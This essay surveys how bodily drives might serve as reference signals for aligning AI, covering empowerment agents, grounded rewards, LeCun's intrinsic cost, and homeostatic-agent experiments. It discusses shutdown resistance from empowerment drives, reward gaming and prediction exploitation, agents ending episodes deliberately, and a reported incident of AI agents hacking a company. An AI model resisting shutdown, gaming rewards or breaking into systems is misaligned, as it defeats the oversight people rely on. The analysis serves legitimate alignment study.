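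If people have a built-in drive to imitate those they admire, or to win their approval, it could attach to almost any custom, and the genome would have little control over which. The same child could learn to keep promises in one family and to protect a gang in another. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, cites Darwin's view that the moral sense grew out of parental and social instincts, and argues that changes in how people raise children may be altering that sense. An AI system with human-like social instincts would also need a good upbringing.

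### Could a drive reach honesty?

Honesty is harder for built-in drives to reach than compassion. In Byrnes's sketch, social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. If Ben imagines that Anna is looking at a saxophone, his steering subsystem can't respond to that, because it has no concept of saxophones. By the same reasoning, it can't detect that Anna believes something false.

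Honesty would have to develop indirectly. Ben might lie to Anna, see her hurt when she finds out, and lose her approval. But this teaches him to avoid getting caught. A flattering lie that Anna never discovers makes her happy and like him more, so both of Byrnes's social drives would reward it. Imagining her disappointment might still deter him, since thought assessors can react to people who aren't there. How often that happens would depend on what he had learned.

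People seem to care about honesty to some extent. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people reported the result of a private die roll or something similar, and were paid more for reporting some results than others. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. The data best fit the explanation that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Culture also seems to matter. Gächter and Schulz (2016) ran a die-rolling experiment in 23 countries and found more dishonesty in those with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud.

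These studies didn't measure or change any bodily signal, so they can't show whether a built-in drive supports honesty or people learn it in some other way. The experiments on isolated mice changed the drive itself, and the placebo experiments at least changed how people felt pain. A comparable test of honesty would reduce people's reaction to disapproval, perhaps with a drug, and measure whether they lied more about a die roll that nobody else could check.

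## What could play the part of the body in an AI system?

An AI system has no blood sugar to regulate and no skin for other people to touch, so developers who wanted to copy the brain's arrangement would need a substitute for the body. The substitute would be a *reference signal*, which stays the same while the main model learns and which developers use to train or judge that model. Pain plays this role in a child, since burns and stings still hurt however much the child learns about stoves and wasps.

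Existing proposals replace bodily signals with signals from the machine's own condition, from the people it serves, or from a rule in the designers' code. The choice matters because a body's state is a better guide to evolutionary success than to what a company wants. Genes spread only if the bodies that carry them survive and reproduce, so signals about the body's state roughly tracked whether genes would spread. A company that sells a care robot needs the patient to be well, and the robot's battery matters only as a means to that.

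### A machine that can break

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that regulate their own condition and can register damage. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, go further in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), arguing that AI systems should be vulnerable and mortal because having something to lose could lead them to care about others.

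A typical simulated agent starts over when it dies, and its sensors and motors never wear out. In the design that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose, the environment can damage the agent's sensors, its motors and even the program that chooses its actions. For example, its eyesight could get worse as its energy runs low. Some states are also permanent, and the agent can't restart after entering one.

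The agent's basic drive is to stay out of those states. Since it can't foresee every danger, the team suggests that it should maximize *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result,

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

A robot that can reach eight different states has an empowerment of 3. If it loses a wheel and can reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1. A robot that has stopped for good stays in the same state whatever it tries, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that keeps its empowerment high therefore also avoids death.

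The agent learns the rest. Its world model has to include the agent itself, so that it can predict whether a plan will leave the agent able to see, move and recover. A better outlook counts as positive valence. A threat that the agent can't resolve at once produces stress, which signals that its model or behaviour needs to change. This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward, but it uses survival instead of set points.

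Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent to develop concern for people because it will depend on them. For example, a robot on a space mission has a reason to protect the engineer who repairs it. They also suggest that an agent will extend its sense of self to whatever it can predict and coordinate with, including other agents.

The argument from dependence holds only while the robot depends on people. A robot that learns to repair itself no longer has this reason to protect the engineer. The argument from coordination favours predictable people, which is a difficulty in eldercare, the paper's first example of a use. A confused patient who refuses her medicine one day and asks for it twice the next is hard to coordinate with, yet she most needs the robot's concern. The team also cites a simulation in which agents helped a partner only when their own drive included the partner's needs,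 which suggests that designers would have to build the concern in.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about caution has a similar gap. An agent can learn that opening a glass jar is easy to undo and that smashing it is very hard to undo. They expect an agent that has learned this kind of lesson to avoid drastic, irreversible actions, the kind people most fear from powerful AI. But the agent's drive penalizes only the loss of its own options. The drive would not penalize an action that permanently harmed people and left those options intact, unless the agent needed those people.

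This design has counterparts to hunger and pain but nothing like the mouse neurons that respond to isolation and reunion. It also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since a permanent shutdown reduces its empowerment to zero. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. This is more a hope than an argument, since people also share each other's vulnerability and still go to war.

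A machine of this kind wouldn't need a metal body. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the 2026 revision of his series, Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet with lifelong quadriplegia. Byrnes adds that programmers can simulate hormones if they turn out to matter for intelligence.

### Using people's feelings

The signal could instead come from human bodies. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) argue that an aligned AI system must model people's feelings and the bodily states behind them.

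It is hard to learn what people want by watching them, because behaviour depends on both wants and beliefs, and an observer can't separate the two. Suppose Ben takes an umbrella whenever the chance he gives to rain, multiplied by a score for how much he minds getting wet, is more than 1. If he thinks rain is 90% likely and his score is 1.2, the result is 1.08. If he thinks rain is 10% likely and his score is 11, the result is 1.1. He takes the umbrella in both cases, so an assistant that only watched him couldn't tell how much he minds getting wet.

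Asking Ben is unreliable because people often describe their own preferences poorly. Sennesh and Ramstead also object to training on human ratings, which in their view just puts the raters in the place of the reward function. Bodily signals would provide further evidence, but they need interpretation too. A fast heartbeat can come from attraction or exercise, so the system would have to model Ben's beliefs and his body together.

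Their account of feeling begins with a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*, which finds food by steering towards stronger smells. Biologists call this kind of steering *taxis*. The worm's sensory neurons respond to relative changes in a smell. If γ is the strength of the smell where the worm is, the signal is roughly

*r* = rate of change of log γ

If the smell rises from 10 to 11 units in a second, *r* is about 0.095, the same as for a rise from 100 to 110. *r* is negative when the worm moves away from the food and zero when it moves sideways. Other neurons monitor the worm's internal state and change how much each smell counts.

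Sennesh and Ramstead propose that valence began as a signal like *r*, and that later animals came to navigate their own bodily states in a similar way. A cold animal that is warming up would then be moving "uphill". As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the good feeling comes from improvement rather than from being in a particular state.

In this proposal, the fixed part is a person's physiology, and the system learns to estimate how that person's feelings depend on it. The proposal lacks a reason for the system to act on the estimate. Psychopathic offenders can understand other people without caring about them, and a casino could profit from an accurate model of its customers' feelings. Developers would still have to make the system's reward depend on how people feel. They would also have to train the estimator separately, or the system could learn to change its estimate of a person's mood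 instead of the mood itself.

The science is also at an early stage. Sennesh and Ramstead chose the worm partly because it doesn't learn which cues come before which outcomes, so its behaviour reflects what it senses now. They accept that a human version of the model would have to include memory, expectations and other people, all of which heavily influence human feelings.

### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

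In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose using measurements of people to reward AI systems. They object that human raters usually judge a system's advice before anyone has followed it, and they prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences. A system that suggested a cake recipe would receive its reward after someone ate the cake and reported that it was tasty. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could come from exam results.

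They mainly want to make AI systems more capable. Raters can't reward a good strategy they don't recognize as good, so a system trained on ratings can't get far beyond its raters. But they also propose a way to steer the system. A neural network would take the system's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single reward, and the user's feedback would adjust that network.

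Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the network begins with this formula:

reward = extra hours of sleep + extra thousands of steps

A plan that adds 4,000 steps a day but cuts sleep by an hour scores 3. A gentler plan that adds 1,000 steps and an hour of sleep scores 2, so the assistant recommends the harder plan. The user soon complains of exhaustion, and the network reduces the weight on steps to 0.4. The harder plan now scores 0.6 and the gentler one 1.4. Most of the learning comes from the measurements, and a little feedback determines how much each one counts.

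The assistant would also learn a world model. Before suggesting a gym or a health podcast, it could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say about it. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to Kulveit's account of the brain, because the data from the user's watch arrive at a known place and the system learns to connect its concept of a gym to them. Unlike the brain, however, the system receives signals from someone else's body.

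However, only the measurements are fixed. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the genome specifies the circuits that turn bodily states into reward, whereas here a network learns to turn the measurements into reward. One advantage is that the network can be retrained, which people can't do to their own hypothalamus when it makes them want too much sugar. But the reward then ultimately depends on how satisfied users say they are, which can differ from how well they are doing. Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent would find ways to game such a reward.

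The choice of measurements is another weakness. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes hunger, pain and health, but also profit, sales and "likes". Natural selection shaped animals' signals over hundreds of millions of years, according to whether the animals left descendants. A company would probably start with whatever it could measure easily and often, such as "likes", rather than evidence that someone's life has improved, which is much harder to collect.

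Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, says the company is building a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a system could have a reward from the start, as a newborn animal does. But it would have no human writing to learn from, so any concern for people would have to come from the reward and the people it met.

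### A discomfort score in the designers' code

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022 that designers should write the basic drives themselves. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, one part of the system would compute a single number for the agent's discomfort. Some of this discomfort comes from the *intrinsic cost*, which covers things like damage to the agent or breaking a coded rule. Training can't change the intrinsic cost, but a trainable *critic* predicts its future values. In slides, LeCun (2022) described the intrinsic cost as the place for "hard-wired drives and behaviors".

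The critic learns from memories of past states and the intrinsic cost that followed them, as *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a household robot's designers set the intrinsic cost of a fall at 1. The robot has crossed puddles ten times and fallen three times, so its critic gives a puddle a cost of 0.3. If walking around the puddle has an energy cost of 0.1, the robot takes the longer way. It can then use its successful plans to train a quicker system that avoids puddles without planning, much as people form habits.

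LeCun's design is very similar to Byrnes's model of the brain. The intrinsic cost does the job of the steering subsystem, and the critic that of the thought assessor that predicts valence. LeCun presented the design as a route to AI that is controllable and even empathetic. But someone still has to decide what the intrinsic cost should contain, and Byrnes replied in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to such AI only if someone solves that problem.

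A cost function that penalizes falling over is easy to write because a motion sensor can detect a fall. One that penalizes human suffering is much harder to write because no simple rule identifies suffering in camera pixels. The function could instead use the world model's learned concept of suffering, but this brings back Turner's problem of locating a concept inside the model, and the location may change as the model keeps learning.

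Engineers could wait until the system has learned the concept and then look for it. Byrnes doubts this would work for a system that never stops learning. Engineers would have to examine millions of unlabelled concepts and keep pausing the system to check them again, while a less careful competitor let its system run at full speed.

Since 2022, researchers have mostly built the world-model part of LeCun's design. These models belong to a family called *JEPA* (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of every pixel. *VJEPA* (2026) describes how they plan. The user supplies a goal, such as a photograph of a cube on a shelf, and the planner looks for actions that minimize

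cost = (distance between the predicted outcome and the goal)²

The planner measures the distance between its compressed descriptions of a state and the goal. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade and colleagues (2026) describe the performance of earlier planners of this kind as "promising yet still limited". They train the descriptions so that this distance better reflects how hard the goal is to reach from a given state.

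The photograph stays fixed while the robot works, but it specifies a task rather than a drive. The next user can supply a different photograph, and nothing in the robot's objective makes it protect itself or anyone else while it carries out the task.

An experiment with one of these models shows another difference from an animal. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that controls a simulated robot in a maze and repeatedly adjusts its plan to lower the predicted cost. They ran the plans from 720 saved positions to measure how far from the target the robot ended up. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

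The target didn't change, but the planner compared it only with its own predictions while adjusting a plan, and it found plans that exploited errors in those predictions. An animal also plans with predictions, but if it wrongly expects a meal to be filling, signals from its stomach soon correct the error. The team reduced the actual error to 20.2 by generating plans that resembled recorded movements and using the world model only to choose among them.

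Other researchers add a separate safety cost, and their planners try to maximize reward while keeping the expected safety cost within a limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that the results depend on learned costs and on how well the test's rules match physical dangers. If a robot's cost estimate overlooks glass doors, the robot can walk into them while its estimated cost stays within the limit. LeCun's intrinsic cost, by contrast, was supposed to not depend on learning.

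*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI Labs, and that he considers language models a dead end. When Forlini asked him about recent incidents, such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). If that is right, the safety of his own design would depend on how its intrinsic cost is defined, and his outline leaves most of that open.

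### Language models learn to predict first

Developers add a language model's preference signal only after a long first stage of pure text prediction.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the first stage to perception. A person in the model's position would hear only other people's conversations, which would switch every few minutes to a different year, place and set of speakers. They think this helps explain why models make things up, because a fantasy story and a news report can be equally good guesses about what comes next. It also means none of the input describes the model's own condition. A language model learns the word "hunger" from millions of other people's descriptions, without the earlier experience of being hungry that a baby has.

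The preference signal usually comes from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard method,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose A only half the time, training moves the two scores closer together. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

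Developers often keep the reward model unchanged while they train a system against it, so it is a reference signal in a narrow sense. But it is a poor substitute for a body. It predicts what raters would say, based on a limited number of comparisons, and developers commonly build it from a language model, so it may share the blind spots of the system it evaluates. The stomach, by contrast, is separate from the cortex, and whether it is empty doesn't depend on what the cortex predicts.

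Language models also learn from signals that are harder to manipulate. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more while a program checked its work. Like pain, a proof checker gives quick feedback that the learner can't argue away. But it checks only whether a proof is valid, which has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

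Chen and Macosko conclude that alignment may be a problem of "architectural under-specification". The brain evolved many drives that check and balance one another, whereas developers add a preference signal to an already trained network. They also point out that this late training can reduce a model's performance on some tests.

The point about timing is fair, but an AI system's goals wouldn't need to be as complicated as the number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem suggests. Many of those cells control things like swallowing and breathing, which an AI system doesn't do. Reward models are also complex, often large networks that can respond to subtle features of an answer. But they depend on human opinion and on the data developers happened to collect, and adding a hundred more scores learned from the same raters wouldn't fix that.

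Opposing drives could still help in another way. A reward model usually gives a response one score, so a very friendly tone can make up for a false statement. Developers could prevent this by scoring friendliness and accuracy separately and requiring a minimum for each. An animal's needs work a little like this, because food can't make up for a lack of air.

Kulveit and colleagues were more concerned with the missing loop between acting and learning. In 2023 they wrote that developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, so a model's effects on the world rarely influenced its own training. They expected this to change as models learned from published text written by earlier models, from conversations with users, or continuously while people used them. Active inference predicts that a model in such a loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions, even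 if nobody intended it to.

By late 2026, models routinely worked as agents that saw the result of each action before choosing the next. This closes the loop between action and perception within a task, though it doesn't necessarily change what the model has learned. Closing the loop completely would make a language model more like an animal, but it wouldn't give the model a drive. According to Kulveit, a predictor without fixed priors would mainly try to make its surroundings more predictable. That could be a problem for people, who are not very predictable.

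### What if language models are enough?

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence, so he focuses on future systems that learn more like brains. Their programmers would have a "reward function slot" to fill, and the wrong code in it would produce a system indifferent to people. For example, he says MuZero, a program that learns games by reinforcement, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

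A language model with no reward still writes sensible text because it imitates people. Unlike a brain, it turns its predictions directly into behaviour. When it predicts a kind reply, it writes one, whereas predicting that a nurse will be kind doesn't make a person kind. The model can therefore pick up good behaviour from writers who had bodies and drives. Byrnes agrees that imitation makes language models fairly easy to direct, but he argues that it also prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know. He says they fall "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

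Results in mathematics count against the claim that imitation holds language models back. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models couldn't just repeat answers they had seen. The claim about running a company is harder to judge. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted autonomously, as Forlini reports, but a break-in takes much less time than building a business over several years.

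Byrnes could answer that the mathematical results come from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. That may be true, but it would mean that language models already have a reward function slot and that developers are filling it now. His warning about indifferent systems would also apply to these models, at least to the extent that reward rather than imitation shapes their behavior.

If language models lead to general intelligence, one part of the brain's problem becomes easier. The genome had no way to refer to a concept like "honesty", but developers can write the word. A trained language model has learned roughly what the word means, and a reward model can learn to score answers for honesty. Turner's problem of finding a concept inside the learner therefore matters less when developers and the model share a language. The problem remains because a model can learn the word's meaning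 without learning to value honesty, and because the reward model's concept of honesty is also learned.

The order of training is harder to copy, because a model usually forms most of its concepts before it receives any preference signal. Developers could try adding reference signals from the beginning. For example, they could train a model to predict both the next word of a piece of medical advice and what happened to the people who followed it. Its concept of good treatment would then form around recovery rates as well as how doctors write. Kulveit's hypothesis predicts that this would tie the concept to outcomes more firmly than adding the same data at the end. Developers could test that on small models by varying only when they add the data.

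Developers could also keep the signal going after a system is released. Hunger and pain continue throughout an animal's life. Well-fed mice gradually stopped working for food when it no longer relieved their artificial hunger. A language model's preference training normally ends before people start using the model. A hospital could keep comparing an assistant's advice with what happened to patients and use the results in later training, though many of those results would take months or years to arrive.

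## How have artificial agents with built-in needs behaved?

A program can easily simulate a need for energy by storing one number, lowering it a little at every step and raising it when the agent eats. Most experiments on agents with needs therefore use a simulated body. They also use Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward.

An agent can regulate its energy well without the binding that Kulveit's hypothesis describes. It may just have learned to eat whenever its energy is low. An agent with binding would value paths, tools and partners for their expected effects on its body, and would value them differently if its needs changed.

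### Skills that nobody rewarded

Naoto Yoshida has built many agents with built-in needs. The early ones, in Yoshida (2018), learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, all from a single internal reward.

Later agents also had to learn how to move. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021), agents controlled their own low-level movements, and rewarding the change in distance from the set points worked better than the other reward definitions the team tried. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a later simulation in which agents learned to move their whole bodies. The agents got no reward for movement itself but had to move to reach food.

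Agents showed the widest range of skills in Crafter, a survival game used to test AI agents. Crafter usually rewards agents for specific achievements. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, the agents' only aim was to keep their bodies near the set points, and they still learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters.

Planning can also develop from simple needs. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents had to keep several decaying variables near their targets while moving as little as possible. When resources were sparse, the agents stocked up in advance. The researchers calculated the best possible behaviour mathematically for the simplest worlds, so planning there was part of good regulation and needed no separate drive.

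These results support part of Kulveit's argument, since a few fixed targets can produce many skills nobody specified. But they are evidence of regulation rather than binding. Standard reinforcement learning uses the set point only to calculate rewards during training. If researchers deleted the set point after training, the agent would behave as before, because it senses how much energy it has but not how much it should have. By contrast, when the rats were deprived of salt for the first time, they immediately approached a lever they had always avoided.

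Most of the settings are also simple. Yoshida and colleagues list versions that use camera-like images, continuous time and a real robot, but these are still laboratory tasks with a few needs. They also describe work by Dulberg and colleagues (2023), who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. In complex environments, this worked better than a single learner.

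### Finding food by sensing energy

One of the smallest experiments comes closest to showing a concept forming around a bodily signal. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), an agent has three levers, and only one provides food. It can't see or smell the food. At each step, it can pull a lever or rest, and the food's location has a 1% chance of changing.

The agent's energy has a set point of 0 and falls by 0.05 per step. The right lever delivers food 90% of the time, and each portion adds 0.12. The agent dies if its energy reaches −1 or 1. These numbers make careless strategies fatal:

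| Strategy | Average energy gained per step | Average change after using 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 0 | −0.05 | starves |
| Pull levers at random | 0.036 | −0.014 | starves slowly |
| Always pull the right lever | 0.108 | +0.058 | dies of overeating |

To survive, the agent has to keep track of the food and also stop eating when it has had enough.

Yoshida compared an agent that sensed only its energy with agents that also had a memory and received their last action as an input. He then froze the connection strengths so that the agents could not learn during the tests. The simpler agent survived for long only when the food happened to stay in one place. The others could follow the food as it moved, and they did better when they received the last four energy readings instead of one. Yoshida suggests that several readings make it easier to detect a change in energy.

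An agent that tracks food in this way must represent the food's location in its memory. It can infer that location only from how its energy changes after each action, so the representation depends on an internal signal. This fits Kulveit's claim that concepts form as a brain learns about its bodily signals. But the agent had no other senses, so the representation could hardly have depended on anything else. Yoshida also measured how long the agents survived and did not examine what their networks represented.

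The experiment also gives some support to Byrnes's view, because a comparison agent that received the reward itself as an input learned faster than the agents that had to work it out from their energy.

### A world model in a body with four needs

None of these experiments requires a world model that predicts the future explicitly. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) proposes that a world model could develop inside an agent's network simply because the agent has to stay alive, but does not demonstrate this.

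*EVAAA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare agents with and without an explicit world model. It is a three-dimensional virtual world in which an agent must keep its food, water, temperature and tissue damage within safe limits. The agent can see, smell, feel heat and detect collisions, and its reward depends only on its internal variables. Training starts in open fields with food and water, and later levels add obstacles, a predator and cold nights.

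The team tested three algorithms. One, DreamerV3, learns a world model and trains on experience simulated by that model. Its agents survived longest at every difficulty level, while the two algorithms without a world model managed only the easiest. Without the ability to sense their own internal variables, the agents failed completely.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Kulveit's hypothesis, because it combines a learned world model with fixed bodily targets. The agents clearly needed the bodily signals. But an agent that can't tell whether it is hungry or thirsty will make bad choices however it represents the world, so this need doesn't show how the agents' concepts of food or shelter depended on the signals.

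The agents' skills also transferred poorly to new tasks. Eight human volunteers did almost perfectly on a set of these tasks, and all the algorithms did much worse. Training on harder levels didn't reliably help. Some agents that couldn't find food in a maze caused their own deaths, apparently because they had learned to end an episode that was going badly. That strategy makes sense only in a simulation that restarts, and restarting is one of the features Christov-Moore and colleagues want to remove.

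### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

All these agents looked after only themselves. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Kingson Man tested what would make an agent feed another agent.

The simplest environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The simulation restarts if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

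The possessor learned under four conditions:

- It sensed only its own energy.
- It could also see its partner's energy, but this had no effect on its reward.
- It couldn't see its partner's energy, but its partner's need counted towards its own.
- It could see its partner's energy, and its partner's need counted towards its own.

When the partner's need counted, the possessor's total drive was

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

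In this environment, an agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when its energy is high. The possessor therefore received a reward proportional to the difference, 2.95, for restoring its own energy, and half as much for restoring its partner's.

Seeing a partner's energy level did not by itself make the agents holding food help more. Agents whose own drive included the partner's need did learn to help. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

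The results were similar when Yoshida and Man placed the agents in a corridor where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the other. They also made the task more realistic by hiding the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor could learn to read expressions by comparing its own with its own energy, and then apply what it had learned to its partner. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived:

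| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an estimate of the partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Partner's estimated need counted as its own | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent in the corridor uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1. A partner that started at the set point and never got food would last about 333 steps, so the scores in the top row are roughly what we would expect with no help.

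This resembles the findings on psychopathy, but the result in the simplest environment is close to being true by definition. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for an agent that has food and cares only about its own energy, so a reward based only on that energy could hardly have taught it to share. The experiment confirms that information about others doesn't create a motive to share. It doesn't show that an agent would develop this motive by itself, since the researchers added it to the reward formula.

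It also isn't a fair test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' idea that dependence leads to care. The possessor depended on its partner in the sense that the simulation ended when the partner starved, but a well-fed possessor could not improve its state any further and lost no reward when the simulation ended.

The ability to read expressions is more interesting for binding. The possessor learned what its own energy "looks like" and used this to interpret its partner, much as Ben uses his own feelings to read Anna's in Byrnes's sketch. Training this ability helped, but partners survived surprisingly long even without the training. Yoshida and Man aren't sure why. Perhaps even random readings varied enough with the partner's energy to be useful.

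This worked because both agents had the same single need and expressed it in exactly the same way. A care robot's needs and expressions differ from a patient's, so it couldn't learn what the patient's grimace means by monitoring its own battery level.

The final environment was a two-dimensional field where both agents could move, collect food and share it. At every step, each agent had about a one in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Agents whose needs were linked learned to rescue each other. The networks were still small, with layers of only 64 units, though training took 20 million steps. The rescues could still be a learned routine for keeping two numbers near zero, although they look more like concern than pressing a button does.

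### A network that adjusts its own learning

Man had earlier worked with Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google on a different kind of vulnerability. In *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), a small neural network classified handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network chose whether to "ingest" the current digit, which would change its learning rate. It trained two copies of itself on recent images, one with the changed rate and one without, and chose the rate that gave better accuracy. The researchers compared this method with a constant learning rate and with one that changed at random.

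The researchers also kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that a 0 might count as a 9. With no swaps, the network with a constant learning rate did slightly better. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, it did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When periods of rapid and slow change alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly in the rapid periods but did not readily lower it afterwards.

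Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's stake in its own classifications, since a mistake can damage its ability to learn. But in their published pseudocode, the effect of a digit depends on how the network classifies it. If the network classifies a 7 as a 2, its learning rate falls as the network predicted, so the mistake does no unexpected harm. The benefit may come simply from trying different learning rates on recent data. The team didn't compare their method with ADAM, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of its learning steps.

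This experiment shows regulation but little sign of binding. The network learned to recognise digits from their labels, as an ordinary classifier does, and the researchers wrote the rule for choosing between learning rates. They tested the network only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes.

### Language models with a target in words

In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep to a set point given in their instructions over many steps. In some of their simple simulations, the model had to hold one or more variables near a target, while in others it had to balance objectives that had no upper limit.

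*Notable utility monster like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that the models often ignored the target and started to increase the variable without limit. For example, a model told to keep its food supply at ten units might go on collecting food long after the supply had passed ten. The failures began at different times, but the actions that followed were usually similar. Pihlakas and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the models just lose track of their instructions, because that should produce more varied mistakes.

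It is still unclear why models switch from balancing several limited goals to maximizing one. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* sets out a plan for finding when and why this happens. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so that collecting food for a few steps leads it to keep collecting food. The switch may also happen because the model's training text has far more examples of people trying to get as much as possible than of people stopping at a set amount.

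These simulations used a simplified text format, and the paper first appeared in September 2025, so newer models may do better. The experiment also provides little evidence about built-in drives, because the target existed only in the instructions. The model's failures do suggest that describing a need in words is a poor substitute for building one in.

*Gubernaut* (2026) instead puts the regulation in a separate controller with fixed rules, which maintains an emotional state for an agent based on a language model. The developers recorded five substantive failures. In one, the controller responded to the strength of an emotion without considering whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. It treated contrition as pressure, and the agent's state didn't recover. The developers changed the rule to

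pressure = intensity × max(0, −valence)

At an intensity of 0.8, a valence of −0.5 now produces a pressure of 0.4, while a valence of +0.5 produces none. The revised controller passed a test on a scenario the developers had held back.

The developers tested the controller with several families of language models, so this approach is closer to practical systems than a lever-pulling agent. But the controller can work without any of these models learning what its signal means, and it can regulate very well without changing a model's own concepts.

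### Changing the set point after training

A direct test of binding would change the reference signal once an agent has finished learning, and see which of its preferences change too.

Suppose an agent lives in a cold simulated valley. It can eat berries when it is hungry. When it is cold, it can collect coins, buy a key and open a shed that contains a coat. Its reward depends only on its temperature and energy. Researchers train it with a temperature set point of 37 until it reliably gets the coat, and then lower the set point to 35.

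If the agent's temperature is 36, the coat would raise it to 37. Under the old set point, this change reduced the squared distance to the set point from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. Under the new one, it would increase the squared distance from 1 to 4, for a reward of −3. The agent should now avoid the coat and lose interest in the key and the coins, but still want berries when it is hungry.

The agent mustn't learn this by putting the coat on again. Researchers could stop it from entering the valley but let it keep practising inside its world model, as DreamerV3 does during training. They would compare two agents. One uses a world model to predict temperature and energy, then calculates the reward from those predictions and the current set points. The other predicts only each action's reward, based on what happened before the change.

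| Preference | Agent that predicts its bodily state | Agent that predicts only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | should disappear | should remain |
| Key and coins | should disappear if fully bound | should remain |
| Berries | should remain | should remain |

The first row mainly checks that the setup works, because an accurate prediction of temperature almost guarantees the result. The key and the coins are more informative. An agent may keep collecting coins out of habit, or its world model may not predict far enough ahead to connect a coin with warmth. Researchers could add more steps between the coin and the coat to find where the connection fails.

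A third agent would test whether the order of training matters. It would first learn to predict the valley without signals from its body, as a language model first learns to predict text, and receive the temperature signal and reward only at the end. If Kulveit is right about the value of early bodily signals, fewer of this agent's preferences should follow the new set point, even if it had kept itself just as warm before the change.

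Researchers should also look inside the networks. They could find the activity pattern that represents expected warmth when the agent sees a coat, and suppress it. A cold agent whose preference depends on that pattern should then stop fetching the coat, but still recognise it well enough to walk around it. If the agent fetches the coat anyway, its preference must depend on something else.

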